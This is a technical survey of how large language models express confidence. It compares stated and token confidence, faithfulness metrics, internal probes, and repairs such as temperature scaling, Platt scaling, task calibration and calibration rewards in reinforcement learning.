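In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) explored whether a model can infer its sampling temperature from its own output. When they asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for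 love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affects the text, which then affects the report. They present the cases as illustrations and note that the model's judgments weren't always accurate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether two GPT and two Gemini models could report their own temperature. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Even when the researchers kept only temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, accuracy was no better than chance. The models also judged their own temperature no better than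 other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

A confidence number gives a model even less evidence of its sampling temperature than a full sentence does, because "95" looks the same at every temperature. We therefore have no good reason to expect a model to adjust its stated confidence for the sampling settings, and the user has to make that adjustment.

Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could instead draw several answers without showing them, then report how well they agree. Its stated confidence would then be based on sampled confidence, so it would take as much compute and miss the same errors. Song and colleagues would not call this introspection, because an outside user could do the same sampling with the same amount of compute.

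## Checking stated confidence against the model's own odds

Studies comparing a model's stated confidence with its own probabilities have reached conflicting conclusions. Tian and colleagues' results favored stated confidence, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better on less common questions. Kim and Kang, who cite both results, tested how much the measurement can change the outcome.

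### The same answers in three contexts

Kim and Kang asked five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. For every question, they kept the answer, its stated confidence and its verdict fixed while changing the text that came before the answer. They fed each version back to the model and measured the answer's token confidence, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

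| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. That AUROC was higher than token confidence's after a bare question but lower than token confidence's after the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 pairs.

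Switching from a bare question to the original prompt barely changed the average expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence, but only because large changes in opposite directions canceled out. The absolute gap in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 after a bare question, and the switch moved that gap by an average of 0.287. In 8 of the 20 pairs, the switch changed which measure had the lower ECE, counting only cases where the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero in both contexts.

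After a bare question, mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 pairs. After the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. To see how this produces a flip, suppose that every answer gets the same score, close to the averages in the study. The ECE is then the distance between that score and accuracy:

| Score | ECE at 70% accuracy | ECE at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
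| Token confidence after a bare question, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt, 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

On the easier questions, stated confidence is better calibrated than one version of token confidence and worse than the other. On the harder questions it is worse than both, but by very different margins. A claim that one signal is better calibrated therefore means little without the prompt and the model's accuracy.

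Most of the change comes from the instruction to answer briefly. Adding it to the bare question raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a lone "Paris" gets a low probability whether or not it is right. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts asked for a single letter and the signal with the higher AUROC was always the same under both.

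The headline figure thus depends partly on an extreme starting prompt. If that prompt already asks for a short answer, changing the context moves the ECE gap by only 0.113, and no flip is statistically clear. But published studies use both kinds of prompt. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 studies and found that 11 stated the context. Six of those read the model's probabilities under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five under one that did. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

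### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also placed other answers after "Guess:" and had the models write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. When the models had answered wrongly, they gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

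Wording affected stated confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, and they gave wrong answers slightly more confidence than that other form. Absurd answers taken from unrelated questions got a low average confidence of 0.183. Stated confidence can therefore help detect an answer of the wrong kind, but it is a poor way to check a plausible one.

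### A procedure for a fair comparison

Kim and Kang turn their results into a reporting checklist, which can also serve as a procedure:

1. Generate the answers and save the full prompt and decoding settings.
2. Make sure that the stated confidence, the token confidence and the verdict all refer to the model's own answer. Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead lowered token confidence by 0.458 on average in the original prompt.
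3. Read token confidence in the context where the score will be used. To decide whether to show a model's own answer, this is the prompt that produced it. Save the chat template and the position where the answer starts.
4. State how the token probabilities are combined, for example as a geometric mean or as the first token only.
5. State the grading rule. Requiring an exact match changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.
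6. Report AUROC as well as ECE, and say how the ECE groups its answers.
7. Resample the questions and recompute both signals on each resample. Call one signal better only if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, and check this in a second context if the claim is meant to be general.
8. If the model rates a supplied answer, report its source and exact wording.

The third step also applies to any threshold or correction. Kim and Kang fitted a correction for token confidence in one context and applied it in the other. In all 20 pairs, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied.

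### Whether hedges match the samples

An evaluator can also check a model's wording against samples of the model's own answers, without knowing the correct answers. The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues (2024) is 1 minus the gap between an answer's decisiveness and the share of samples that don't contradict it.

A plain average of this score is misleadingly high for models whose samples mostly agree. A model that never hedges scores 0.95 if its samples agree 95% of the time. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten groups by how well the samples agree, averages faithfulness within each group, and weights the groups equally. On cMFG, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

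Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* gives it for any wording unrelated to confidence. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If agreement is spread evenly from 0 to 1, wording that ignores it can score much higher:

| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
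| A random level of decisiveness between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "50% sure" | 0.75 |
| Matches the samples exactly | 1.00 |

Real models score low on this scale. In 2024, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt, because they never hedged. The best score with a prompt asking for hedges was 0.70. *MetaFaith* (2025) found scores near or below 0.5 without such a prompt and gains of up to 0.2 with one, though no single wording worked best for every model. In 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias reported scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models. A model that called every answer a coin flip would score higher than all of these while giving the user no useful information, so an evaluator should also report the correlation between decisiveness and agreement. Yona and colleagues plotted the two for some of their best-scoring cases and found only a weak correlation.

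### How sampling settings move the yardstick

Faithfulness compares a model's wording with its sampled confidence, which depends on the decoder. The rows below use the earlier question, whose leading answer has a probability of 0.60. Suppose the model either says it is 60% sure or doesn't hedge at all. Each wording stays the same across the rows, and only the settings for the comparison samples change.

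| Settings for the samples | Share giving the answer | Faithfulness of "60% sure" | Faithfulness with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| T = 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

At T = 0.5, the unhedged answer looks more faithful than the honest one. Grouping by agreement only partly fixes this. On questions with two possible answers, a model whose wording exactly matches its samples at T = 1 has a cMFG of 1.00. The same wording scores about 0.90 against samples at T = 0.5, even if the answers cover every level of agreement evenly.

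Low temperatures also leave some groups empty, because they push agreement toward the top of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) notes that cMFG gives each empty group a score of 0.5. If a model's samples always agree at least 60% of the time, six of the ten groups are empty, and perfect wording scores only (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 0.70.

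The paper's revised score, cMFG\*, averages only over the range of agreement that the model shows. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same revision because a narrow range is common in reasoning models, and it reports results separately for three estimates of the model's confidence. The revision restores a score of 1.00 for perfect wording, but it also raises the baseline. Over a range from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that never hedges scores 0.80. To interpret a cMFG\* value, readers therefore need the score for unhedged answers over the same range.

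How the displayed answer is decoded seems to matter less. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports a cMFG of 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 with unmodified sampling and 0.80 with top-p at 0.7. The comparison samples should still be drawn at T = 1 without truncation.

Measured agreement also depends on how the answers are compared. If half the samples are "Hawaii" and half are "Honolulu, Hawaii", agreement is 100% when answers only have to avoid contradicting each other, but 50% when they have to be equivalent, as semantic entropy requires.

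### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

Stated confidence may track the model's odds so loosely because the network represents the two separately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for separate representations using linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to predict some quantity, and its weights define a direction in activation space. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence the model would state.

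Both probes worked in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. But the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Probes at right angles can still give correlated predictions, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The stated-confidence probe still kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

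Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information it needs but fails to express it. That may be too optimistic, because the accuracy probe reads the network before the model answers, so it can measure how hard a question is but not whether a particular answer is right. The similarity between the directions also depends on the method. When they computed each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 with one that also asked for a solution.

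Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But in their combined prompt they ask for the confidence first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The result shows that asking for both changes the network's internal state, which is a good reason to ask for confidence separately, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes the change.

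### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence tracks. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing another task would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each confidence score, one for predicting this choice and one for predicting whether the answer was right.

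Stated confidence predicted the choice better, by 0.16 on average across models, datasets and prompts. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token confidence predicted both about equally well, with an average difference of 0.015. In those models, token confidence also identified right answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

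This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 80% confidence, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, even if it poorly predicts which answers are correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

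Kumaran takes this as evidence that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, not just a noisy estimate of correctness. But a mistaken estimate could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of geography, states 95% confidence on geography questions and 70% on others, and withholds any answer below 80%. The error affects both the stated confidence and the decision to answer, so its effect would remain after Kumaran's correction without predicting correctness. Under either interpretation, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will commit to its answer than that the answer is correct.

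The activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, show a similar split. A probe on activations from just after the model answered, before it was shown the choice, predicted what it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

### Whether models act on their confidence

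A model's internal confidence may still influence its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first without and then with an option to abstain. Token confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models.

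To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it processed the questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% when they pushed the activations toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them toward high confidence.

The size of this effect is somewhat overstated. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the best option was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close, so pushing along it lowers the probability of abstaining partly because of how the direction was chosen. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this by taking the direction from high and low stated confidence before any mention of abstaining, and removing the part shared with token confidence. Pushing toward low confidence still raised abstention. Pushing toward high confidence had a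 smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

Models also follow explicit confidence thresholds, but loosely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to their fitted model, with a threshold of only about 46%, GPT-4o would abstain half the time even when its confidence was 80%.

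The causal evidence and the commitment results are compatible, because a model can act on a signal that only weakly predicts whether its answers are right. When the push toward low confidence made Gemma 3 abstain on two thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right. With the opposite push, it answered nearly everything and got 53.7% right. A probe of its activations just before it answered distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than token confidence at 0.62. On these obscure facts, at least, the researchers found no better information inside the model that a more honest report of its confidence could have used.

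## Repairing confidence at decoding time

Many models are fairly good at assigning higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, but the probabilities are far too high. Arithmetic on the network's outputs can lower these probabilities without changing the model's weights. Most of these adjustments require a set of questions with known answers.

### One fitted temperature

The simplest repair, called temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number chosen to fit the data. For questions with fixed options it takes four steps:

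1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the intended use, and set some aside for testing.
2. Record the raw logit or log-probability of every option.
3. Choose the T that minimizes the loss below.
4. For each new question, divide by this T before the softmax and report the result as the confidence.

loss(T) = −average of ln p_T(right answer)

The search is cheap. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) simply tries 60 temperatures between 0.2 and 20. Writing β for 1/T, the slope of the loss is

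d(loss)/dβ = average of (expected logit − logit of the right answer)

where the expected logit is the average over the options, weighted by their tempered probabilities. An overconfident model expects higher logits than the right answers turn out to have, so the fit raises T until the two averages match. There is only one minimum, because the expected logit never falls as β rises. But the fit matches only this one average, so confidence can still be wrong at particular levels.

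In an early demonstration in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained model looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

Newer methods often fit several temperatures. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits one for the whole model, then another for each question type with at least ten calibration questions. It keeps the question-type temperatures between 0.5 and 5, which limits the error that a small group of questions can introduce. Temperatures applied one after another multiply, so a user also has to know which temperature the software has already applied. For one group of questions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model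 in an Afternoon*, the software had already applied 0.50 and the fitted total was 2.10, so the remaining factor was 4.2.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* instead fitted its temperature by minimizing ECE on 1,000 held-out questions, and it states that a temperature can't change AUROC. That is true for questions with two options, but the experiment used four. With four options, a temperature can change AUROC because it can change the order in which questions rank by confidence, as it did for the earlier pair.

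### Two questions that need different temperatures

The earlier reward example shows how a single temperature can fail. Training multiplied the odds of one answer by 7.4, which adds 2 to its log-odds. Suppose the original probabilities were calibrated, and training does this to the leading answer on two kinds of question, one where that answer is right 60% of the time and one where it is right 90% of the time.

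| Original probability | After training | Temperature that restores it | Result at T = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 5.9 | 72% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.9 | 83% |

Temperature divides the log-odds, so to restore the old log-odds it must equal the ratio of the new log-odds to the old. That ratio is 2.41/0.41, or about 5.9, for the first question and 4.20/2.20, or about 1.9, for the second, so no single temperature corrects both. If the two kinds of question are equally common, T = 2.6 minimizes the loss. It lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.09, but answers to the first kind are still overconfident and answers to the second are now underconfident.

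A repair with two parameters can do better here. Platt scaling, which *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses for language tasks, turns a single score s into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The user fits a and b to a list of scores and labels marking each answer right or wrong. If s is the log-odds of the displayed answer, setting a = 1 and b = −2 restores both 60% and 90% exactly.

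Now suppose training favors the less likely of two answers, raising it from 40% to 83%. It becomes the model's first choice, and no temperature can restore the original order, because even an infinite one only brings both answers to 50%. Platt scaling with b = −2 correctly gives the displayed answer 40%, but the model still displays the worse answer. If the reward instead lowers the top answer from 95% to 72%, the same correction lowers it further, to 26%. A fixed shift works only if training pushed every displayed answer the same way, which is unlikely with a reward model.

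### A temperature for every token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep the model frozen and add one small layer that computes a temperature for each token from the model's internal activations. Every logit at a position gets the same temperature, so the ranking of the candidate tokens doesn't change. The method needs access to the activations, so it can't be used on hosted models.

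The training data were general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, so the method needs no labeled questions from the intended task. If the model's top token matches the answer, the loss rewards probability on that token, with weight 1 − α. If it doesn't match, the loss pushes the distribution toward equal probabilities for all tokens, with weight α. At α = 0.5, a layer with full control over the probabilities would give the top token a probability almost equal to its accuracy. At α = 0.6, it would give a top token that is right 60% of the time a probability of only 50%.

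The researchers used α = 0.5 and tested three chat models from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These are the average ECEs:

| Test | No repair | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The method's gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA are large, but ECE overstates its benefit for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TriviaQA. There, a single temperature and a temperature per token gave nearly equal ECEs. The single temperature lowered the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.185, while a temperature per token left it at 0.200.

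The simpler method, a single fitted temperature, did better in a later test. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted both methods to about 60,000 questions from each dataset. They then sampled ten answers per question from the adjusted probabilities, computed confidence from those answers, and measured calibration error over groups of equal size. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error was 0.487 at T = 1, 0.315 with a separate temperature for each token, and 0.155 with a single fitted temperature.

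The fixed-temperature results need checking. The reported error is 0.319 at T = 0.5, well below the 0.487 at T = 1. The model got only about a third of these questions right, so an error of 0.487 must come mostly from overconfidence, and a lower temperature should make that worse. Perhaps the two labels are swapped, or the setting labeled 0.5 flattened the distribution. The fitted temperature still gives a lower error than either, but its gain over ordinary sampling may be smaller than it looks.

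Both groups blame filler words for the other method's weakness. Xie and colleagues argue that a single temperature is fitted to the many tokens that carry no facts, and Lamb and colleagues argue that the added layer overfits to those tokens. Differences in the data may explain more than filler words do. Lamb and colleagues fitted and tested on the same kind of question, where a single temperature can be enough. Xie and colleagues fitted on general instructions and tested on exams and trivia, and a single temperature cannot adjust to that change.

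### Fitting to the base model instead of the answers

If a base model is available and well calibrated, its confidence can take the place of known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* sets out the method:

1. Give both models the same unlabeled questions with fixed options.
2. Keep only the questions on which they choose the same option.
3. Find the temperature for the post-trained model that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.
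4. Apply that temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers.

The second step is essential because the base model's confidence refers to its own choice. When the post-trained model has switched to a better answer, copying that confidence makes it underconfident. Such questions also push the temperature up without limit. In the example where training raised an answer from 40% to 83%, a higher temperature moves the 83% toward 50% but never below it, so the closest fit to the original 40% requires an infinite temperature. The paper extends this result to any number of options, but it isn't always true for more than two, because a finite temperature can still fit best if both models practically rule out a third option.

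On 57 subjects from MMLU, the method lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted with known answers reached 0.097, but it was fitted separately for each subject on a small validation set. With more labeled questions, it would probably have reached a lower ECE than the method did.

After three successive stages of post-training, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE on medical exam questions of 0.149 (supervised fine-tuning), 0.251 (DPO) and 0.252 (RLVR). Adjusting a single temperature lowered the ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 at all three stages, removing most of the extra miscalibration that appeared after DPO.

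The method still relies on the base model being calibrated on the questions at hand, which nobody can confirm without the correct answers. When the researchers used three base models from other companies to repair GPT-4o's confidence, the best-calibrated one gave the best result. The method also fits the temperature only on questions where the base model and the model being repaired agree, but applies it to the questions where they disagree as well.

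### When the questions change

A fitted temperature can do harm on a different kind of question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice exams, with temperatures fitted either to similar exam questions or to general instructions. They also tried a method that fits temperature-like parameters and the model's weights together. These are the ECEs:

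| Model | No repair | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from general instructions | Joint fitting on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The temperature fitted on exam questions worked best for all four models. The one fitted on general instructions made two of them worse than no repair. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which trains models to make decisions among fixed options, found that its temperatures didn't always transfer to a new benchmark either. Its method now replaces any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that a poorly matched temperature can't make the model more confident.

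Joint fitting is meant to produce a model that doesn't need a new temperature for each task. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift instead of using one temperature for all of them. Training fits the weights to labeled examples with the usual cross-entropy loss, and adjusts the multipliers and shifts to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions. Raising entropy doesn't require answers, but it doesn't naturally stop at the right level of confidence. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings with the lowest ECE, so they still used known answers to determine how much to raise the entropy.

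The method is a form of retraining, since it changes the weights, and it can reduce accuracy. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% when the method used general instructions as training data. When it used exam questions, it gave a worse ECE than the matching temperature for all four models. Collecting a few hundred labeled questions from the intended task therefore seems a better first step than joint fitting. The extra training may be worthwhile for a model that must handle many kinds of question.

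### Correcting the probabilities before choosing an answer

Every repair so far can leave the model displaying the wrong answer with an honest confidence. Tomov and colleagues correct the probabilities first and then choose the answer from the corrected ones. Their method, task calibration, works for tasks with a limited set of outcomes, such as a rating from 0 to 4 or a choice between calling a tool, asking for information and abstaining:

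1. Draw 20 responses to each question and convert each one to an outcome.
2. Compute the share of responses for each outcome.
3. On questions with known answers, fit a map from these shares to the frequencies of the true outcomes.
4. For a new question, apply the map and choose the outcome with the lowest expected loss.

The map has the form

corrected probabilities = softmax(W × ln(shares) + b)

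where W is a matrix and b a list of shifts, one for each outcome. Unlike a temperature, this can reverse the order of two outcomes. It needs no log-probabilities, so it works on hosted models.

The last step matters when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the corrected probabilities for ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the loss is the distance from the true rating. Choosing 4, the most likely rating, gives an average loss of 0.90, while choosing 3 gives 0.70.

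Tomov and colleagues prove that with a perfect map, no other rule that uses only the shares can have a lower average loss. In practice, the method did best in nearly all of their 32 combinations of model and task. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the average error in rating how similar two sentences are from 1.18 to 0.67, while applying one fitted temperature to the shares left the error at 1.18. When another model rated the correctness of responses, the learned map never gave the top rating, because a lower one was closer to the truth on average.

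Two of the results need careful interpretation. On SimpleQA, where a model could answer or abstain, three of the four models improved to a score of zero after the correction, probably by abstaining on every question. On MMLU, the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B rose from 80% to 90%. That gain is surprisingly large, because the map can correct a preference for certain letters but can't be used to learn which answers are true, since a letter such as B stands for a different answer in each question. The gain needs checking before anyone relies on it.

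The proof applies only to the average over many questions. Each task also needs its own map, and every question in the task must have the same set of possible outcomes. Open factual questions don't meet this condition unless the user reduces them to a simpler choice, such as whether to answer or abstain.

### One temperature for the text and another for the score

Temperature can correct a model's confidence without changing its text. The model can generate its answer with greedy search or at T = 1, and the user can then compute the confidence by dividing the stored logits by a temperature of 2.5. The answer and its accuracy stay the same. Sampling the text at T = 2.5 would instead introduce many unlikely tokens.

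The fitted temperature applies only to the options used to fit it. In the earlier example, where one token has probability 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01, applying a temperature of 2.5 to the whole vocabulary would cut the first token's probability to 0.006. A temperature fitted to four option letters is therefore useless for scoring the tokens of an open answer. The user has to fit a new temperature to whole-vocabulary probabilities or apply Platt scaling to the answer's final score.

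Confidence measured by sampling is harder to adjust without changing the text. Lamb and colleagues sample at the fitted temperature, which affects which answers appear. A user who prefers to sample at T = 1 can correct each answer's share of the samples afterward, but temperature scaling can't change a share of 100%. The simplest solution is a lookup table that replaces each share with the accuracy of calibration answers that had the same share. If unanimous calibration answers were right 80% of the time, every new unanimous answer gets a confidence of 80%.

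Some repairs change the text a model generates but don't give the reader a better confidence figure. Li and colleagues, who advised against sampling where a model is unsure, also used their counts of how often tokens of each rank were correct at each level of confidence. They stopped the decoder from choosing ranks that were correct less than 5% of the time at a given level. With a very small Qwen model on GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a 32-sample majority vote from 38.6% to 47.1%. Ordinary min-p sampling, which also excludes unlikely tokens but doesn't use these counts, reached 46.6%, so most of the gain came from truncation in general.

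### What rescaling leaves unchanged

These corrections don't change the confidence the model states in its text. If its answer includes "I'm 99% sure" and the repaired score is 72%, the reader sees only the 99% unless the application removes it or shows the repaired score. Putting the repaired score into the prompt and asking for a rewrite might help, but the new wording would come from the same decoding process and would need its own test.

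A user can also rescale the stated confidence directly, but *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows how little this may achieve. It fitted a temperature to the stated confidences of a model trained with RLVR, using questions from MedQA, a medical exam. The best temperature, about 47.9, compressed confidences between 50% and 100% into a range from 50% to 62%, so a stated 99% becomes 52%. (A stated 100% would stay at 100% at any temperature, so it must first be lowered slightly, and its new value depends on the size of that reduction.) The new numbers were less misleading, but their order was the same, so a user who withheld the least confident tenth of the answers would have withheld the same ones as before.

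Rescaling can seem to improve this choice when the threshold is fixed, because lowering the confidences lets fewer answers pass, and those that do are more often right. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* reports higher accuracy after rescaling among answers above each confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have had much the same effect.

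Corrections that use more than one score can somewhat improve how answers are ranked by confidence. Per-token temperature scaling uses the network's activations, and task calibration uses the probabilities of all the outcomes. But a correction gives two answers the same result if its inputs for them are identical. If a model states 95% confidence in both a true date and an invented one, a correction that uses only that number cannot distinguish them.

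## When the model must be retrained or its internal state read

A developer who wants the true date and the invented one to get different scores has to train the model to write different numbers or take the confidence from somewhere other than the text. Both options require access to the model's weights, so users of a hosted model depend on its provider for them.

### A reward for an honest number

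Standard RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

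reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

average reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns the most by stating the true probability. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
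|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

An honest report scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which has no squared error, while an honest 70% has an average squared error of 0.21. A logarithmic penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers even with the correctness term, because it has no upper limit. An honest 50% would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

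RLCR corrects only the stated confidence. The best policy is still to give the most likely answer every time, so sampled confidence can reach 100%, as it does under RLVR.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the supporting paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA and six other datasets of factual, scientific, common-sense and mathematical questions.

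| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR's ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance, which is how a model would score if it claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Elsewhere its ECE was 0.21, less than half of RLVR's but still large. The classifier is a second model of the same size, fine-tuned to predict whether each answer is right, so it roughly doubles the compute needed to run the system.

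RLCR's advantage over the classifier was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR alone. The classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

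### Models that almost always say "95"

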